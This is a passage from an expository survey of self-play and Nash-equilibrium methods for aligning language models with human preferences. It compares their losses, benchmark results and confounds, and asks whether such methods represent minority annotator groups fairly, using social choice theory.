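Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates. Their method, INPO, adds the KL penalty and uses ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game. It compares the log ratios of two responses, which removes the rescaling constant because the constant is the same for both. For responses y and y', define

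h(y, y') = log[π(y)/π(y')] − ητ · log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] − (1 − ητ) · log[π_t(y)/π_t(y')].

After an exact update, h(y, y') equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates against π_t. INPO does not calculate this difference. It draws two responses from the current policy, asks a judge which is better, and minimises

E[(h(winner, loser) − η/2)²].

Each label records only which response won one comparison, but the responses are random draws from the current policy, so over many pairs the labels carry the same information as the win rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss differs from the one with exact win rates only by a constant, so both have the same solution.

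In the three-group population, a beats b in 65% of direct comparisons, so a loss computed only on this pair would raise a above b. But the same policy must also fit b's 80% win rate over c and c's 55% win rate over a. Starting from equal shares with no KL penalty, the best fit puts b's log ratio 0.017η above a's, which is η times the difference between their win rates against the current policy (0.550 for b and 0.533 for a).

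The proof requires random pairs from the current policy, but the experiments used selected ones. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues drew eight responses and trained on the best and the worst. The loss therefore sets the same target gap, η/2, whether the best response won narrowly or easily. This problem affects SPPO less because each response's target is its own estimated win rate.

A knockout tournament chose the best and worst responses when the judge was a preference model. In a majority cycle, the winner can depend on the order of the matches. If the judge always follows the majority in the three-group population and a meets b first, a wins that match but loses to c, so c wins the tournament. If b meets c first, b wins that match but loses to a, so a wins the tournament.

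*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called DNO. The theoretical version uses a response's win rate against the current policy as its reward. It fits the policy's log ratios to the differences between these rewards using a cross-entropy loss, which compares predicted probabilities with target ones, instead of a squared loss.

The practical version of DNO collects several responses from the model, adds responses written by GPT-4, and uses GPT-4 as the judge. It trains only on pairs with a large difference in quality. Wu, Sun and colleagues point out that it uses DPO's loss and that GPT-4 scores each response numerically. A single set of scores cannot produce cyclic preferences, so this version mostly tests repeated DPO with fresh responses and help from a stronger model.

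### Do more opponents represent more people?

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single opponent is too narrow for preferences that come from many annotators and standards. Their method, MNPO, trains each policy against several others, which they claim captures diverse preferences better than a two-player game.

When all players share one preference model, however, the extra opponents add no information about annotators. The theoretical update averages a response's win rates against the opponents, and this average equals its win rate against a single opponent that picks one of their policies at random. In the three-group population, b wins 35% of comparisons with a and 80% with c. Its average against one opponent that always produces a and another that always produces c is therefore 57.5%, the same as its win rate against a single policy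 that produces each half the time.

Opponents therefore supply responses for the annotator groups to judge. Adding opponents does not change the fact that 60% of annotators in the two-group population prefer a to b. If all the other players always produce a, no response has a higher average win rate than a, so the policy still does not produce the minority's favourite.

The opponents in the main version of MNPO are earlier versions of the model. In each round, the judge compares responses from the current policy, and the earlier policies enter the loss only through their log ratios. They pull the new policy towards the model's own past, much as a reference policy does. Wu, Huang and colleagues themselves count INPO's reference policy as an opponent and so classify INPO as a three-player method. Pulling the policy towards earlier versions could make training more stable, which is a reasonable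 aim but a different one from representing people who disagree.

Another version gives each player its own reward model, which comes closer to representing different groups. Developers could fit one reward model to each annotator group, so that each player would learn from a different group's judgments. In the two-group population, without a KL penalty, the first player's best policy would always produce a and the second's would always produce b, whatever the other player did. The developers would then have two policies and would still need to decide which response to give.

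In their experiments, Wu, Huang and colleagues used three general reward models (ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene-RM) rather than annotator groups, and reported the results for each player's policy separately. They also acknowledge that this version is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, because players with different preferences no longer play a constant-sum game.

### Benchmark scores

SPPO, DNO, INPO and MNPO all have published results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts. In the benchmark's usual 2024 setup, GPT-4 Turbo judged whether a model's answer was better than one GPT-4 Turbo had written. Because AI judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for length. The scores below are length-controlled.

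Wu, Sun and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SPPO on about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using a third of them in each round. Its score rose from 17.1% to 28.5%, and the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the Mistral model improved from 12.6% to 23.3%.

Scores on other tests changed less. The Mistral model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and ended at 7.59. Its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 65.7 to 66.8 after two rounds, then fell to 66.4.

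Rosset and colleagues report a larger gain on AlpacaEval, from 7% to 33%, after using DNO to train Orca-2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. This gain is relative to the starting model, so it combines the effects of the loss, the fresh responses and the help from GPT-4. The benchmark's judge also comes from the same model family as the judge used in training.

Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 8B trained on example answers and ran three rounds of training, with a new set of prompts each time. Wu, Huang and colleagues also ran three rounds, starting from Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned model. They replaced the benchmark's judge with GPT-5-mini because they considered GPT-4 Turbo outdated.

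The table gives the AlpacaEval scores from these comparisons. For Mistral, the DPO figure is the best of three rounds run by SPPO's developers. For Gemma, the MNPO figure is for the version that uses earlier policies as opponents.

| Starting model and year | Start | DPO | SPPO | INPO | MNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2024) | 17.1 | 24.2 | 28.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B (2025) | 16.0 | 28.5 | 32.8 | 42.6 | – |
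| Gemma 2 9B (2025) | 50.2 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the starting models and judges differ between rows. The gaps between methods also change a lot from row to row. INPO led SPPO by 9.8 points with Llama but by only 0.1 with Gemma, and its lead over DPO fell from 14.1 points to 1.7. A stronger starting model may leave less room for improvement, and different settings or judges could also matter. In each row, the researchers' own method scored highest, so independent tests would be more convincing.

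MNPO's lead was clearer on Arena-Hard, where it scored 52.3%, compared with 48.0% for INPO, 45.6% for DPO and 45.0% for the starting model. SPPO scored 43.9%, slightly below the starting model. The MNPO policies trained with different reward models scored 56.0% to 59.6% on AlpacaEval and 50.3% to 51.2% on Arena-Hard.

Many of the smaller differences could be noise. With 805 prompts, the standard error is roughly 1.6 points for a win rate near 28% and roughly 1.7 points for one near 57%, so MNPO's lead of 1.2 points over INPO on AlpacaEval is weak evidence that it is better. Differences between implementations are also large. Snorkel, a company that had already trained the same Mistral model with repeated DPO and PairRM, reached 26.4%, while the DPO run by Wu, Sun and colleagues reached 24.2%. That gap is about as large as the one between SPPO and Snorkel's model.

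The absolute scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2025 comparison with GPT-5-mini as judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.9% on AlpacaEval and GPT-5 scored 72.8%. Rankings also depend on the benchmark's prompts. The untrained Gemma model scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B on AlpacaEval (50.2% to 29.4%) but lower on Arena-Hard (45.0% to 59.2%).

### What the gains can and cannot be due to

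Self-play could improve scores because it handles preferences that no reward model can represent, but there are other possible explanations, such as its use of fresh responses from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues note that methods trained on such responses usually outperform those trained on a fixed dataset. A fair reward-based baseline should therefore also collect new responses in each round. The DPO baselines for Mistral and Llama did, so fresh data alone cannot explain the leads of SPPO and INPO in those comparisons.

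Zhang and colleagues also trained models with DPO and INPO using two judges, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model that can represent cyclic preferences.

| Method | Reward model as judge | Preference model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| INPO | 37.6 | 42.6 |

With the reward model, INPO still led DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval. This lead must come from how INPO trains the model rather than from handling cycles, because preferences based on scores contain no cycles. If the response with the higher score always wins, the highest-scoring response is the Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the game and the reward objective have the same solution.

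Switching to the preference model added 5.0 points for INPO but only 0.2 for DPO. INPO may have made better use of preferences that a reward model cannot represent. Another possible explanation is that the preference model was more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which the preference model outperformed the reward model on RewardBench, a test of how well such models identify the better response.

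The KL penalty explains little of the difference between INPO and SPPO. With the preference model as judge, INPO scored 41.6% without the penalty, 1.0 point lower than with it. This version targets the same unregularised game as SPPO, which scored 32.8%, so most of the gap must come from the form of the loss, the selection of pairs or the tuning. MNPO's main version also learned from a reward model, so its gains do not show a benefit from representing cycles either.

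Length is another confound. Over three rounds, SPPO increased the average length of the Mistral model's answers from 1,676 to 2,163 characters, and IPO increased it to 2,760. PairRM ranked the final IPO policy above the final SPPO policy, but GPT-4 Turbo gave IPO a length-controlled score of only 20.1%. Wu, Sun and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers.

PairRM's preferences defined the game, so an equilibrium policy would have won at least half of its comparisons with IPO. The final SPPO policy won fewer than half, so it was not an equilibrium. A policy closer to the equilibrium might have written longer answers and scored worse with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so a higher benchmark score is not evidence that training came closer to the equilibrium.

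### The Nash-MD summarisation study

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on a text summarisation task and compared it with RLHF. The algorithm samples from a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. Sampling exactly from this mixture would require a sum over all possible summaries, so the practical version samples one token at a time. Training uses the preference model's output as the reward, with a KL penalty.

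"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" trained a policy to write summaries by playing it against a mixture of itself and the starting model, and tested eight weights for the starting model. At a weight of 0, the policy plays only against itself, which is pure self-play. At a weight of 1, it plays only against the starting model. Google's PaLM 2 Large then compared the summaries that the resulting policies wrote.

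| Weight of the starting model | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

The policy with a weight of 0.125 also beat every other model in the study, so it is a Condorcet winner among them. Some mixing with the starting model therefore seems useful. But 59.8% is the best of several results, and the scores do not change smoothly with the weight.

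Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one method is better than another. The RLHF baseline used a reward model and Nash-MD used a preference model, so differences in the quality of these models could affect the result. They also did not tune the methods extensively.

The policy trained only against the starting model beat that model in 94.3% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2, compared with 99.0% for RLHF and 98.2% for the best mixture. This is surprising, because training against the starting model might be expected to produce the highest win rate against it. The KL penalty may explain the result, since once a policy beats a weak opponent almost every time, further changes can raise its win rate only slightly but still increase the penalty.

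A win rate against one opponent can mislead. RLHF did slightly better than the best mixture against the starting model, but lost to the mixture when the two were compared directly. The results also contain a cycle. RLHF beat pure self-play with a win rate of 51.1%, pure self-play beat a policy made by averaging past parameters with 51.2%, and that policy beat RLHF with 51.0%. These margins are so small that sampling error could easily have produced the cycle.

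### Whose preferences the experiments contain

These experiments used AI models as judges both during training and when measuring the main results. None of them used separate groups of people.

| Method | Judge during training | Judge of the main results |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | PairRM, which learned from pooled human choices | GPT-4 models |
| DNO | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| INPO | Reward model or preference model | GPT-4 models |
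| MNPO | One or more reward models | GPT-5-mini |
| Nash-MD | Preference model | PaLM 2 Large |

A pooled preference model can retain some disagreement. If PairRM's probabilities matched the share of annotators who prefer each response, it would predict that a beats b with 60% probability in the two-group population. It would not record that the other 40% always come from the same group, or that they rank a last. SPPO could therefore train a model to produce a without any sign in the training data that the same people are outvoted every time.

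Other ways of using a judge discard even the proportion of annotators who prefer each response. If a judge always chooses the response that most annotators would prefer, a majority of 55% has the same effect as one of 80%, as in Kreweras's majoritarian version of the maximal lottery.

A single AI judge such as GPT-4 does not represent a divided population unless developers design it to. The main benchmark scores have the same limitation, since a policy could score 60% either by giving everyone a slightly better answer or by serving 60% of users well and the rest badly.

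Higher scores on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard are therefore not evidence that self-play represents annotators' differing preferences. To test that claim, researchers would need to know each annotator's group and report how often each group prefers the trained policy.

### Computing cost and use in practice

Self-play needs new responses and judgments in every round. SPPO generates five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 300,000 responses in total. Comparing every pair of responses to a prompt requires ten judgments, or 600,000 across all prompts. A reward model would need to score each response only once.

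The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of responses. Eight responses form 28 pairs, but INPO's tournament needs only 11 comparisons. Four matches divide the responses into winners and losers, three more find the best of the winners, three find the worst of the losers, and a final match compares those two. Over 60,000 prompts, this reduces the total from 1.68 million comparisons to 660,000.

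Wu, Sun and colleagues also tried estimating each win rate from only the best and worst of the five responses. After three rounds, the AlpacaEval score was 28.3%, almost the same as the 28.5% with all five, and the answers were shorter. This saved little computation because they still generated all five responses and used PairRM to choose the two.

SPPO's 600,000 comparisons are affordable with a small AI judge, but the cost would be a serious obstacle with human judges. If developers asked ten people about each pair to measure how a population's preferences divide, they would need 6 million judgments. A preference model trained once on human choices avoids the need to collect new ones, but may be less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

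MNPO requires further computation and storage. Its main version must calculate the probability of each training response under several earlier policies, which means storing those policies or their results. The version that uses different reward models must also train a separate policy for each one.

The SPPO, DNO, INPO and MNPO experiments trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are not evidence of how companies train their largest assistants. Wu, Huang and colleagues say that the deployed systems InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on the standard Bradley–Terry approach.

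Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) extended self-play to image generation in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, adapting INPO to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two text-to-image models. They replaced INPO's squared loss with a logistic one like DPO's and trained on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of human choices between images. They report better results than earlier preference-based methods. Their game still has only one preference probability for each pair of images, so it too pools the choices of different annotators.

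## What majority preference gives a minority

The published self-play experiments pooled everyone's choices, yet several papers present the equilibrium of the preference game as fairer to people who disagree. Swamy and colleagues write that the equilibrium never "makes a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy". Munos and colleagues argue that it can fit diverse preferences better than a reward-based policy, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) cites this argument as part of the method's appeal. Liu and colleagues go further and say the equilibrium preserves minority preferences without an explicit penalty.

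The argument starts from the claim that large sets of responses often contain no Condorcet winner. Without one, the equilibrium policy mixes at least three responses, while a fully optimised reward-based policy usually produces only one. The mixture is supposed to represent groups that the reward-based policy would ignore.

We don't know how often real populations lack a Condorcet winner, since the strongest theorems concern small panels of annotators. When there is no such winner and there are no ties, the equilibrium is proven to mix responses. But a policy can mix responses without giving each group a fair share of them. Halpern and colleagues write that in a cycle the maximal lottery "records the unresolved disagreement". The mixture shows that no response beats all the others, but its proportions come from the margins between responses and may have little to do with the size of each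 group.

### When the majority has a clear favourite

The argument fails for the two-group population because a is the Condorcet winner. The equilibrium policy always produces a, which is the first choice of the 60% and the last choice of the 40%. A reward model trained on raw comparisons follows the Borda count and leads instead to b, the first choice of the 40% and the second choice of everyone else. The equilibrium policy therefore gives the minority a worse result than the Borda count does.

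Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the same pattern from the majority's side, in an example where blue corresponds to a and red to b. They call red a counterintuitive result that violates majority rule, and argue that a method that selects Condorcet winners best reflects the population's interests. But blue is the last choice of 40%, and we can't tell from the rankings alone which colour is better for the group.

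Borda doesn't protect minorities in general. The 40% get b in the two-group population only because the majority ranks it second. If the 60% ranked the responses a, c, b instead, the sums of win probabilities would be 1.20 for a, 1.00 for c and 0.80 for b, and the reward-based policy would also always produce a. In the three-group population, the reward-based policy always produces b, the last choice of the 20%.

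The two-group population is also a counterexample to the statement by Swamy and colleagues, if 40% counts as a significant portion. Their accompanying example can't be used to test the statement. Each pair of options in it has either a unanimous preference or an even split, and three of the options form a cycle. Everyone must then hold the same circular preferences about those three, which leaves no minority to make unhappy.

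A weaker version of the statement is true. If everyone in a group prefers one particular response to everything the equilibrium policy produces, that group can make up at most half of the population. Otherwise, a policy that always gave that response would win more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy. Reward-based policies don't guarantee this limit. In the two-group population, 60% of people prefer a every time when the policy always produces b. The equilibrium therefore prevents a majority from being consistently disappointed in this way, but not a minority, even one of 49%.

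### Two responses and a narrow majority

Majority preference cannot cycle between only two responses, so the argument from mixing does not apply. Many disputes involve just two options, for example when a prompt asks for a yes or no answer to a moral question.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a prompt on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. An accurate reward model gives the first response a slightly higher score, and without a penalty the best policy produces it every time. They call the extreme loss of minority views "preference collapse".

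The preference game gives the same result. A policy that always produces the majority's response wins 51% of comparisons against one that always produces the minority's, so it is the only equilibrium. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that both methods ignore how narrow the majority is. If 2% of the population changed sides, both policies would switch completely.

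Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models using the example of a population split evenly between two options. A small error in the reward model can give one option a higher score, and training then leaves the half who prefer the other option unsatisfied. But a small error in a preference model can do the same. If it estimates a 50.1% preference for one option, the equilibrium policy always produces that option.

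An exact estimate does not solve the problem either. When annotators are split exactly evenly, every policy is an equilibrium, including the two that each always serve one half, so the game does not favour an equal mixture. If a trained policy alternates between the options, the penalty, the starting model or the training procedure must be the cause.

### Who gains from the mixture in a cycle

The three-group population meets the conditions of the diversity argument, since it has no Condorcet winner and its equilibrium mixes all three responses. But a larger group's favourite does not always get a larger weight. The 35% group's favourite, b, gets a weight of 0.1, while the 20% group's favourite, c, gets 0.3. The table shows how often each group receives its first, second and last choice.

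| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (a, b, c) | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 35% (b, c, a) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 20% (c, a, b) | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The 35% group gets its last choice six times as often as the 20% group. A policy that matched the groups' sizes would produce b 35% of the time, and the 35% group would then get its last choice 45% of the time.

The equilibrium policy ties with every rival overall, but results differ widely between groups. The next table gives the share of comparisons in which each group prefers the equilibrium policy to a rival that always gives the same response, counting ties as half.

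| Rival always produces | 45% group | 35% group | 20% group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **b** | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| **c** | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Against a rival that always produces b, the 35% group almost never prefers the equilibrium policy, and the 20% group almost always does. The policy's overall preference rate is 0.45 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.50. A developer who saw only this figure could not tell whether the groups disagreed with each other or each group was evenly divided.

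A minority can also get nothing from a policy that mixes responses. Suppose we add a response d to the three-group example. In each group, 30% now rank d first and 70% rank it last, and everyone keeps their order of a, b and c. Each of the original responses then beats d by 70% to 30%, so the equilibrium still produces a, b and c with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and never produces d. Yet 30% of the population rank d first, nearly as many as the 31.5% who rank a first.

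Kim and colleagues formalise this by testing whether the probability of a response, divided by the share of people who rank it first, always stays above zero. This is a very weak requirement, since it would allow a group of 40% to receive its favourite 1% of the time. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries both fail it, as the 51–49 example shows.

### How the KL penalty changes each side's share

Developers almost always train with a KL penalty, and the minority's response then usually keeps some probability. That probability is easy to calculate when there are only two responses. Suppose the reference policy produces both equally often. Let 1/2 + ε be the share of people who prefer the majority's response, and let p be the probability that the policy produces that response.

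The majority's response has a win rate of 1/2 + (1 − p)ε against the policy, and the minority's has a win rate of 1/2 − pε. The difference is ε, whatever the value of p. At the regularised equilibrium, the ratio of the two probabilities is therefore exp(ε/τ), which gives

p = σ(ε/τ).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this kind of solution as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

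In RLHF with accurate data, the difference d between the two responses' scores is the log odds, ln((1/2 + ε)/(1/2 − ε)). With a uniform reference and a penalty weight of τ, the policy gives the majority's response a probability of σ(d/τ). When τ is 1, this probability is exactly 1/2 + ε, so the policy reproduces the population's shares.

The table gives the probability of the majority's response for three splits. The two methods' penalty weights are not directly comparable because win rates lie between 0 and 1, while scores are unbounded.

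| Majority | Game, τ = 1 | Game, τ = 0.25 | Game, τ = 0.1 | Game, τ = 0.01 | RLHF, τ = 1 | RLHF, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 51.0% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 52.5% | 59.9% | 73.1% | over 99.9% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 59.9% | 83.2% | 98.2% | over 99.9% | 90.0% | over 99.9% |

No single penalty weight makes each group's share of the responses proportional to its size for every split of the population. A weight of about 0.25 comes close when the population is almost evenly divided, but it gives a 10% minority 17% of the responses. At 0.1, the same minority gets less than 2%. The shares depend heavily on a setting that developers normally choose to keep training stable or to keep the trained model near a trusted one.

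The trained policy's response proportions also depend on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces the majority's response only 10% of the time and the population splits 51 to 49. The trained policy then produces that response about 10% of the time under RLHF with τ = 1, and about 11% in the game with τ = 0.1. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's proportions, so it can favour a minority or a majority for reasons unrelated to what people want. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object similarly to penalised RLHF, describing it as a compromise between a pretrained model with no alignment guarantee and a policy that always gives the response with the highest win rate.

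Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y), which rewards variety. This has the same effect as a penalty weight of 1 with a uniform reference. The policy then produces each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which they call preference matching. Because a uniform reference is unsuitable for text, their practical method covers only responses that resemble natural language.

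One study measured how far trained models were from the distribution implied by the reward model. Compared with standard RLHF, the study's method reduced this distance from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. However, the reward model may itself misrepresent the population.

The two-group population shows how large that error can be. With a penalty weight of 1 and a uniform reference, RLHF would produce response a about 38% of the time, b 51% and c 11%, although 60% of people rank a first, 40% rank b first and nobody ranks c first. Matching works for two responses because one score difference can represent any split, but with three or more it works only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

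A trained policy may also end up far from the equilibrium. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports an experiment with five attributes of a response in which Nash-MD, starting from a small Qwen model, produced a policy that emphasised complexity and verbosity. Yet 60% of annotators prefer a policy that focuses on coherence, correctness and helpfulness. The paper suggests that once the policy beat the starting model on every attribute, it concentrated on those where it could still improve on itself. No rival could have won 60% of comparisons against an unpenalised equilibrium, so the policy followed neither majority preference nor any principle of proportionality.

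### Can a different payoff reproduce the shares?

Each player's payoff in the preference game is its win rate, so one possible remedy is to change the payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where developers choose the function Ψ. Setting Ψ(t) = t gives the original game. They then ask which functions guarantee certain properties when there are no ties.

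A game is Condorcet consistent if, whenever a Condorcet winner exists, the only equilibrium policy always produces that winner. Smith consistency extends this to populations without a Condorcet winner. It requires the equilibrium policies to produce only responses from the Smith set, the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it. The three-group population's Smith set contains a, b and c, and adding d does not change it.

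| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Condorcet consistency, and always mixing when there is no Condorcet winner | Also Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| Smith consistency | Also Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

The conditions in the last two rows assume that Ψ has no jump at 1/2. Squaring the win rates, for example, still guarantees mixing but not Smith consistency. Taking their square roots guarantees neither, so the policy could settle on one response even when that response loses to another.

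The equality in the last row means that whatever one player gains over a tie, the other loses. Shi and colleagues warn that some preference models in use do not guarantee this, because their estimates of P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) may not add to one. A model that favours whichever response comes first would have this fault.

The conditions for Condorcet consistency are easy to satisfy. A preference model can be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it is right about which side wins. Shi and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one for finding the majority's choice. But it also means that the policy does not depend on whether a minority makes up 1% or 49% of the population.

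They add that Smith consistency preserves diversity "at least partially", because the policy must mix when the Smith set has more than one member. But Smith consistency also requires that the policy never produce d in the example above, even if d's supporters make up just under half of the population.

Different payoffs change the proportions of the mixture. With the log odds, Ψ(t) = ln(t/(1 − t)), the weights for the three-group population are about 0.63, 0.09 and 0.28, close to the original ones. Under the rule for three responses, the weights could match the groups' sizes of 45%, 35% and 20% only if c's 55% win over a counted for more than a's 65% win over b, which is impossible with any payoff that increases with the size of the majority.

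Shi and colleagues prove more generally that no payoffs of the following form can make the target policy the only equilibrium for every target that gives all responses some probability. The payoff for two different responses can be any smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this ratio equals the odds that people prefer one response to the other, so comparisons can reveal it. The payoff for two identical responses must be a constant, and neither the function nor the constant may depend on the number of possible responses.

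Part of this result follows from the definitions. Under the Bradley–Terry model without ties, the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet-consistent game must always produce that response, whereas matching requires the policy to produce the others as well. The theorem also shows that giving up Condorcet consistency doesn't help achieve matching if the payoffs are still smooth and independent of the number of responses.

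Dropping that last restriction makes matching possible. In one solution, the first player's payoff is n − 1 when both players give the same response, where n is the number of possible responses. When the first player gives y and the second gives a different response y', the payoff is minus the target probability of y' divided by that of y. This game rewards copying the opponent rather than pleasing annotators, and its payoffs depend on n, which is enormous and unknown for a language model.

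The theorem also doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. If the payoffs are log odds, the reference policy is uniform and the penalty weight is 1, the game has the same solution as RLHF and matches the target exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Under that model, a developer can therefore avoid the impossibility by adding a suitable penalty.

In populations that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, even the target may be impossible to find from pooled comparisons. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, while a second population is split between b, a, c and c, a, b. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, yet a proportional policy would never produce b for the first and would produce it half the time for the second. Kim and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to show that no method based only on pairwise preferences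 can reproduce a random dictatorship, which draws one person and uses their favourite.

### Groups that lose on every prompt

People in the minority on one prompt may be in the majority on the next, so they might accept losing sometimes. Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with two responses, and on every prompt a random 60% of people prefer the first. If the model always gives the response the majority prefers, each person gets the one they prefer 60 times on average, and about 97% of people get it more than 50 times.

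If the same 60% instead form the majority on all 100 prompts, they get their preferred response every time and the other 40% never do. The average over people and prompts is 60% in both cases, and the pooled comparisons look the same.

Averaging the preference game's payoff over prompts gives the minority nothing. A policy can choose its responses to each prompt separately, so the best policy overall is the one that wins on every prompt. Conceding one prompt to the minority would gain it nothing on the others. Asking annotators to compare whole policies would not help either, because the same 60% would prefer the policy that gives them what they want every time.

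In this example, developers could delete every label from the 40% without changing the unpenalised equilibrium. The same is true of the two-group population, but deleting the minority's labels there would change the reward-based policy from b to a.

Political theorists call a group in this position a persistent minority. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), accepts that strict majority rule gives people formal equality, but argues that formal equality fails to explain the inequality such groups face, since it overlooks the power people have simply because many others agree with them. Each annotator in the example has one vote per comparison, but the 40% cannot change the result unless some of the majority join them.

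### The case for majority rule

The main argument for letting majorities decide is that it gives every vote the same weight. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters equally, treats the options equally and breaks any tie in favour of an option that gains support. Favouring a 40% minority would seem to give each of its members more influence than each member of the 60% majority.

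Saunders, in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (2010), replies that equal votes do not require majority rule. Following one vote drawn at random is also democratic and egalitarian, because everyone has the same chance of deciding. May's theorem covers only rules that do not randomise, so it does not exclude this procedure. Over many prompts, drawing a vote at random for each one would give a persistent minority of 40% its preferred response about 40% of the time.

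Choosing responses at random, in proportion to their support, satisfies fewer people than always producing the majority's choice. If 60% of users prefer one of two responses, always producing it gives 60% of them what they want, while the proportional policy does so for 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The proportional policy also gives small groups a share of the responses, regardless of what they prefer. If 1% of annotators preferred a dangerous answer, the policy would give it about 10,000 times in a million responses.

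Majority rule is also better when disagreement comes from mistakes. If 101 annotators each independently identify the correct answer with probability 0.6, the majority is correct about 98% of the time. A proportional policy would give the wrong answer in about 40% of its responses. Liu and colleagues say that preserving minority views matters particularly for prompts that ask for opinions rather than facts. The preference game cannot distinguish these cases, because a 60% majority produces the same payoff on a question of fact as on a question of values.

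The comparison with democracy has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes formal equality, in which each person has one vote, from deeper forms that include an equal part in deliberation and in building coalitions. Annotators have at most formal equality, because they judge one pair at a time and cannot bargain with or persuade one another. The encyclopedia also reports that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. That suggests a minority can gain from voting, perhaps because politicians need its support. A policy in the preference game, however, needs only to win each comparison.

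A rule that gives equal weight to 40 contracted annotators does not give equal weight to the millions of people who use the model. Even among the annotators, those who label more comparisons have more influence. The claim that majority rule respects everyone equally is strongest when the annotators are a representative sample of users and label equal numbers of comparisons.

Critics of majority rule also worry that a majority may abuse its power. In a passage quoted by Democracy Web, Alexis de Tocqueville asked why a majority should be any less likely than one powerful man to wrong its opponents. Democracies normally guard against this with constitutional rights that majorities cannot easily remove. The preference game has no equivalent unless developers add one, for example by excluding certain responses before training.

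Another defence is that majority rule avoids comparing how strongly different people feel. Pooled comparisons contain no reliable measure of strength of feeling, and people asked to report it would have a reason to exaggerate. The usual reply is that majority rule counts a slight preference the same as a vital one, as in the Pell Grant example.

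## How much average welfare each method can lose

A policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons can still leave people worse off on average than another policy would. How much worse depends on how much the comparisons show about strength of preference. If annotators always pick the response they prefer, their choices show how they rank the responses but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Real annotators are less consistent, and they probably waver most between responses they value almost equally. If so, how often they choose one response over another is a clue to how strongly they prefer it.

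Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this clue into a model. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses y over y' with probability

σ(β · (u(y) − u(y'))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each person separately, so the population as a whole need not fit it. The comparison sharpness β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 10, a person picks the better of two responses 73% of the time if the utilities differ by 0.1, and picks the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons if they differ by 1. Everyone has the same β, and in the basic version each person makes one comparison.

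### Why win rates do not reveal average utility

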